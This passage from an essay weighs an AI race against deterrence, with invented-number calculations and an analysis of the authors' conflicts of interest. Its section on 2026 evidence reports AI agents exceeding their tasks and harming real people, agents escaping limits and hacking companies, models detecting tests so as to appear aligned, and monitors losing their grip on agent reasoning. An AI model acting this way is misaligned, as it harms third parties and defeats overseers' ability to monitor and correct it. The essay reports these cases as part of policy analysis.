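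The comparison is less comforting for AI. The physicists could use well-established theory to argue that the disaster would not happen. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such theory and mostly learn what a model can do by building and testing it.

Kent also doubts that three in a million is cautious enough. With eight billion people alive, such a risk amounts to 24,000 deaths on average. He estimates that governments would have to keep the risk of global catastrophe below about one in a quadrillion per year to be as strict about it as they are about radiation. He wants the public to agree on a limit well before a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it.

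Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This is the reverse of "Better dead than Red". Both attitudes fit on a scale where a controlled victory for one's own side is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose a government could either race, and win unless it lost control, or stand aside while its rival won safely. If it values the rival's victory at *v*, it should race whenever its own risk of losing control is below 1 − *v*.

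A government that values a rival's victory at 0.1 should therefore accept any risk up to 90%. Compton's limit implies a value of 0.999997, which means that, compared with the end of humanity, even a Nazi victory would be almost as good as an Allied one. The slogan implies a *v* below zero, so a government that believed the slogan would race however high the risk.

But the rival might lose control too. Suppose a government barely minds a Chinese victory and values it at 0.9. If it thought China's project was safe, it would accept a risk of up to 10% in its own. If it thought China would run a 20% risk, standing aside would be worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so it would accept a risk of up to 28%. And if it expected China to run the same risk as itself, it would race no matter how high that risk was.

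Compton's limit therefore suits a danger that one government can avoid by stopping its own project. Germany had already surrendered by the first test in July 1945. In an AI race, a country that stops by itself still faces the risk from its rival's project. Deterrence appeals to people with a low tolerance for risk because, if it works, it stops both projects.

### A worked example

These judgments can be combined in a simple calculation. **The numbers in it are invented and belong to none of the authors.** A controlled victory for one's own side is worth 1, a rival's controlled victory 0.1 and loss of control 0. A standoff that holds is worth 0.8, because it prevents both disasters but delays some of AI's benefits. The calculation has three unknowns:

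- *q* is the chance that one's own side wins a race.
- *c* is the chance that a race ends in loss of control.
- *k* is the chance that a standoff holds.

Racing is worth (1 − *c*) × (*q* + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)). Deterrence is worth 0.8*k* + (1 − *k*)*F*, where *F* is the value of the race that follows if the standoff collapses. In that race, each side has an even chance of winning, and the chance of losing control is 0.3 higher than *c* because both are rushing.

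For someone who puts *q* at 0.9, *c* at 0.1 and *k* at 0.3, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.91, or 0.819. The rushed race is worth 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.33, so deterrence is worth 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.33, or 0.471. This person should race. Someone who puts *q* at 0.5, *c* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.7 gets 0.275 for racing and 0.593 for deterrence, and should choose deterrence.

The table starts with the first person's values and replaces them with the second person's, one or more at a time.

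| What changes | *q* | *c* | *k* | Racing | Deterrence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.819 | 0.471 | Racing |
| Chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.495 | 0.471 | Racing |
| Chance of losing control | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.317 | Racing |
| Chance that a standoff holds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.819 | 0.659 | Racing |
| Winning and losing control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.317 | Deterrence |
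| Winning and the standoff | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.495 | 0.659 | Deterrence |
| Losing control and the standoff | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.593 | Deterrence |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.593 | Deterrence |

Changing any one of the three chances still leaves racing as the better choice, though only barely if the change is to the chance of winning. Changing any two makes deterrence better. Everyone in the table assigns the same value to each outcome, so people with similar fears can give opposite advice even if they agree about one of the three chances. For example, someone as hopeful about alignment as the first person should still prefer deterrence if they expect a close race and a stable standoff.

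A single fact can change two of the values at once. In Aschenbrenner's account, a long lead makes America more likely to win and gives it time to be careful. Someone who thinks the lead is only a few months should therefore lower *q* and raise *c*, which in the example is enough to favor deterrence. Someone who thinks China would sabotage an American project should lower *q* and might well raise *k*, which would also favor deterrence.

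But the full pattern appears only if a standoff is worth between 0.66 and 0.88. If it is worth only 0.6, perhaps because it means years of hostility and spying, racing stays ahead in two of the three rows where a pair of values changes. It leads 0.275 to 0.257 when the chances of winning and of losing control both change, and 0.455 to 0.453 when the chances of losing control and of a stable standoff both change.

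Whether deterrence is the better strategy also depends on how much damage a failed standoff does. If the race that followed were no more dangerous than any other, changing the chance of winning would be enough by itself to favor deterrence, by 0.587 to 0.495. Critics who think threats of sabotage would make war or a reckless race more likely are in effect arguing that a failed standoff does a lot of damage.

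Fearing the rival less favors racing in this example. If the rival's victory is worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, racing comes out ahead, 0.375 to 0.345, when the chance of winning and the chance of losing control both change. This happens because the example leaves out the option of standing aside, which people who don't much fear a Chinese victory would probably want. Without that option, the higher value mainly makes losing the race less bad.

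People who disagree about probabilities can still give the same advice. In November 2026 two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, debated how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that if the United States is likely to need a global treaty, it should stop antagonizing China.

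Because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go, RAND advises the US government to spend money now on keeping its options open. Its 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy, as described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, includes learning what the most advanced American and foreign AI can do, developing technology to verify possible agreements, and preparing emergency plans.

The invented numbers show why this might be worthwhile. Suppose a government thinks the first and second person are equally likely to be right. Racing is then worth 0.547 on average and deterrence 0.532. If the government could find out who was right before choosing, its average result would rise to 0.706. But it must find out while both options are still available, and a race could rule out deterrence before anyone knew how dangerous the race was.

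### Evidence from 2026 on control

In 2026, more new evidence appeared about the chance of losing control than about any other assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in December that "alignment is not solved" and that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Its researchers study whether a monitor, often another AI that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, can catch bad behavior before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

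This damages the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan. He hoped that readable reasoning would make serious failures relatively easy to detect in the first AGIs, and expected that readability to disappear only during an intelligence explosion. But the properties that monitors rely on are already weakening, even though AI research isn't yet fully autonomous.

AISI also had an accident when it gave AI agents internet access to test their hacking ability. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. Most testing had resumed by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

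Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) consider disaster the likely result of building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recount that other agents, at OpenAI, began escaping their limits in May and were hacking other companies by July. They write that OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and that in August the public learned the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

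These incidents give Aschenbrenner's supporters some encouragement. The failures happened while AI was still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and AISI needed only about two months to improve its precautions and resume most of its work. His plan requires this kind of gradual learning. But if AI research were moving ten times as fast, those two months would bring as much progress as 20 months at the current pace.

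The incidents also showed how hard it can be to know when something has gone wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In October, AISI similarly wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system.

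An OpenAI researcher raises a more basic problem in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. Models have become so good at detecting when people are watching or controlling them that experiments can no longer show how they would behave if they were free. The researcher expects models to seem more and more aligned even when they aren't, and concludes that slowing down will not be enough to limit the long-term risk.

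If that is right, a lead is less useful than Aschenbrenner thinks. He wants to use part of it for tests and alignment research, but six more months of tests would provide little reassurance if the models detected that they were being tested. In the worked example, a longer lead would still raise *q* but might do little to lower *c*. Unreliable tests would also be a problem for the slow, supervised recursion that Hendrycks's group eventually wants, because the supervisors would depend on many of the same tests.

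Most current AIs, however, behave well most of the time. Aschenbrenner drew hope from this in 2024, writing that models often do what their makers meant instead of picking up some strange and harmful habit, but he warned against assuming that the same would be true of vastly superhuman systems. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how much the good behavior of today's AIs reveals about future ones that far outnumber and outthink people.

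Some of the people best placed to judge are not confident. Paul Christiano, who invented the training method that Aschenbrenner expects to fail on superhuman systems, recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told an interviewer that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Like Aschenbrenner, he hopes that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, because if China stole the system partway through the explosion, the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

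Christiano's judgment is compatible with a wide range of values for *c*. Suppose developers combine three approaches, each with a 40% chance of success, and need only one to work. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is about 22%. If they share a weakness, such as a reliance on tests that the models can recognize, that chance could be as high as 60%.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That figure covers every way AI might kill everyone and depends on what companies and governments do, so it is not an estimate of *c*. But it is tens of thousands of times higher than Compton's limit. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is closer to how Aschenbrenner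 ranks the dangers.

Nobody has run a full-speed recursion, so all of this evidence is indirect. It makes a value as low as 0.1 hard to defend for a close race, but it can't show whether the right value is 0.2 or 0.5. In the worked example, racing is still the better choice at 0.5 for someone who expects to win and doubts that a standoff would hold.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers alignment the core problem of AI research and expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years. In *An Alien Mind*, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back from building larger systems if necessary. But he thinks international coordination will be needed to make sure that other developers meet the same safety standards.

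## Whether careers and interests explain the split

The authors may disagree because they judge the odds differently, or because each recommends what suits his job, investments or audience. If the second explanation is right, authors with similar interests should give similar advice, and an author's advice should change when his interests do.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and said he had leaked internal information. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), he replied that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He believed the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's defenses against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that the memo led to his firing.

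Two months later he published his essays and launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. His first backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe and the investor Nat Friedman. The fund bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and data center firms, and bet against industries that AI might hurt. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, and a spokesperson said the fund held almost all of Aschenbrenner's wealth.

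This made some of his former allies suspicious. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that some people who fear extinction from AI think Aschenbrenner "sold out". Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that a large bet on his own forecast gets people in finance to listen to him. Both are opinions about his motives, and the documented facts are consistent with either.

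Aschenbrenner had previewed the argument's themes in a talk to OpenAI's staff, so he didn't invent it for investors. But some former colleagues suspect that he was already planning the fund. By his own account, he gave up close to $1 million in OpenAI equity because he would not sign a promise not to disparage the company (Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

Aschenbrenner's fund also depends much more on his forecast than on the strategy he recommends. If demand for chips and electricity soars, its investments should do well whether Washington races or settles for deterrence. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China seemed to be catching up, which was bad news for anyone counting on a long American lead. Other investors sold AI stocks, but the fund bought them because Aschenbrenner thought the market had overreacted.

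If money had biased Aschenbrenner's judgment, the forecasts he bet on should be the most biased. But Dubach found that most of those forecasts, which were about technology and infrastructure, had come true or were on track by May 2026. Aschenbrenner had expected AI to master a test of graduate-level science within a generation or two of models, and the top score rose from 60% to 94%. His political forecasts did much worse, though some run to 2028. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment held up worst. Investors in AI and people who have spent a year trying to solve alignment both have a reason to hope that it is solvable.

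Aschenbrenner's interests changed in the summer of 2026. By then his fund had grown to tens of billions of dollars and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. When chip stocks fell in July, the fund had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at more than 10% below the market price. That week Aschenbrenner was preparing to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

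In November the fund still managed more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. That included an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Close to half the fund may depend on one of the companies that Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan would merge into a government project. Trillions in public spending would help the companies that supply chips and power, but a merger under government command could limit what a lab's shareholders earn, so if he still wants that project, he supports a policy that could hurt his largest known investment.

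### Wang's letter and his move to Meta

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. Within weeks, Wang was also a named author of the paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues warn against bids for AI dominance.

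The letter behind the advertisement, which Scale AI posted on its website, contradicts the paper less than the slogan does. Wang asked for more government spending on AI, a task force on the workforce, federal agencies ready to use AI by 2027, cheaper energy, and standards for testing AI models. He didn't mention superintelligence or ask for a monopoly. The paper also recommends that America compete hard, and Hendrycks told The Washington Times (2025) that its approach to China "largely looks like strategic competition".

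The tone is harder to reconcile, because MAIM requires Washington to accept that China could sabotage American AI projects. A president who believes he is fighting a war is unlikely to accept that.

Wang's business interest is clear from the details of his letter, though his advice may still have been good. He complained that the government put roughly 90% of its AI investment into algorithms, while leading technology companies spent about 60% on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms. On his figures, copying the companies would have raised the share of the government's AI budget spent on data, which Scale sold, from no more than 10% to 30%. He ended by offering Scale as a partner.

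Wang used competitive language both before and after the paper appeared. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025) reported that in Doha on February 23 he described AI as a geopolitical contest that the United States had to win. In April he told a House committee that the country must stay ahead of China, according to his prepared text, *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025).

On May 1 Wang said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that AI might have "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic", with economic and military strength at stake (CSIS transcript, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). In the paper, that possibility is why rivals would sabotage whoever was about to win. At CSIS he used it to explain why America had to lead, and he didn't mention the paper.

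Wang ran the same company throughout these months, so a change in his interests can't explain the change of emphasis. His audiences may explain it better, since the letter and testimony were for politicians who control budgets and the paper's expert version was for security specialists. That is an inference, and Wang may see no conflict between competing hard and renouncing a monopoly.

His interests may also have followed from his beliefs. He told CSIS that he had visited Chinese AI companies years earlier and found all of them working on facial recognition and surveillance. He then took Scale into defense work although investors and employees were skeptical, and some employees left. He said he chose the business because of his views on China, but he said this after the choice had succeeded.

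In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Wang, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of a dash for superintelligence, took charge of Meta's effort to build it. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named him the company's first chief AI officer and put its AI work into a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Zuckerberg's stated aim partly overlaps with the paper's. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects "extreme concentration of power" and wants everyone to have superintelligence. But a promise to share might not reassure Beijing, which would have to worry that Washington might take over Meta's system before the public got it, or that Meta might lose control of it. By the paper's reasoning, Meta could provoke sabotage even if it sincerely intended to share.

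Wang wrote about the danger of losing control again on November 22, 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Wang wrote that AI models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and he found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". This is close to the paper's position on an intelligence recursion at full speed, so he has been consistent on this point while working for two different companies.

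His remedy, however, was voluntary limits set by companies, whereas the paper relies on threats between governments. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he praised Meta's safety work and cited Zuckerberg's call for all labs to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to improve AI. Lichtenberg adds that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Such limits suit Meta, which makes its money from serving billions of users.

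### Hendrycks and Schmidt

Hendrycks explained the paper's timing later in March 2025, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI models that reason step by step were improving quickly at software and science, and he thought AI might become a much bigger political issue within months. He wanted officials to have a strategy "lying around" when that happened. The best-known strategy at the time was a Manhattan Project, which he thought too escalatory. It also assumed a large lead that America could no longer count on.

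Kevin Frazier had asked Hendrycks why the three authors chose that moment, and Hendrycks did not say why he wrote with Schmidt and Wang in particular. One plausible reason is that Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the head of a defense contractor, could get a hearing in Washington that Hendrycks, the director of an AI safety nonprofit, might not get alone. Hendrycks had spent part of the previous week there, explaining the paper to officials.

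The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* adapts the paper's argument for policymakers. Varun Krovi, the fund's executive director, calls the paper "a call to action" and urges policymakers to adopt it "to ensure U.S. leadership". The statement says that any state seeking AI dominance would face sabotage, but it doesn't spell out the part Congress would like least, which is that this includes the United States.

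Hendrycks has interests of his own, since he runs an organization that gains influence when people take AI risk seriously, and he was then an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He also seems frightened. He told Frazier that he put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50%, down from 80% some years earlier. But working among people with such fears doesn't determine which strategy someone prefers. Aschenbrenner came from the same circles, and before joining OpenAI he worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity with close ties to those circles.

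Hendrycks thinks that interests explain most of what AI companies do. In the same interview, he said that competitive pressure largely predetermines their behavior, that their main activity is raising money for more computing power, and that people pay too much attention to their leaders' personalities. If he is right, his advice to xAI can have had little effect. Wang took nearly the opposite view in November 2026, when he wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". Meta's delay of Muse gives Wang some support, but its spending fits Hendrycks's view. Meta has raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

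Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. This background helps explain why he would write about AI and national security, but it does little to explain his choice of strategy, because a career in technology and defense policy could just as easily have led someone to advocate racing.

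### How much a conflict of interest should count

The financial interests on the two sides overlap a good deal. When Aschenbrenner and Wang wrote, both stood to gain from rapid growth in AI spending, yet Aschenbrenner called for a race to superintelligence and Wang co-wrote a paper arguing against one. Friedman had ties to both men. He helped start Aschenbrenner's fund, and by October 2025 he was leading AI product work at Meta, where Wang also worked.

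Interests explain what these authors agree on better than they explain the split. Aschenbrenner, Wang and Hendrycks all gain money or influence if officials believe AI will soon be extremely powerful. People who doubt that superintelligence is near therefore have more reason to bring up conflicts of interest than people choosing between racing and deterrence.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far such a conflict of interest should lower trust in someone's advice. Suppose racing is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a disinterested expert recommends it 70% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Hearing that expert recommend racing should raise confidence that racing is right from 50% to 70%.

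Now suppose another expert would profit from a race, and recommends racing 95% of the time if it is right and 85% of the time if it is wrong. This expert's recommendation should raise confidence in racing only to about 53%. It is very weak evidence for racing, but it isn't evidence against it. If the same expert advised against racing, the chance that racing was wrong would rise to 75%, because people seldom argue against their own interests.

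Wang's signature on the paper deserves only a little of that extra weight, because the paper also recommends AI-enabled weapons and a stronger AI industry, both of which would have benefited Scale.

The calculation applies only when people have to take an expert's word for something. Anyone can check how much of a given lead a country would have left after a six-month pause, whoever makes the argument. Wang's claim that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use is much harder to check. His letter gave no source for it, and his company sold help with putting AI to use. Aschenbrenner's confidence that alignment is solvable also rests partly on his own judgment as a former insider. In such cases, an expert's stake in the answer is a good reason to look for a second opinion.

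Some of Aschenbrenner's critics worry more about his effects than his motives. A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, told Goldman that a fund of that size is "meaningfully providing capital" for the race. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, fears that officials in Washington who want to speed up AI regardless of the consequences will use the essays to justify it, even if Aschenbrenner doesn't share that view.
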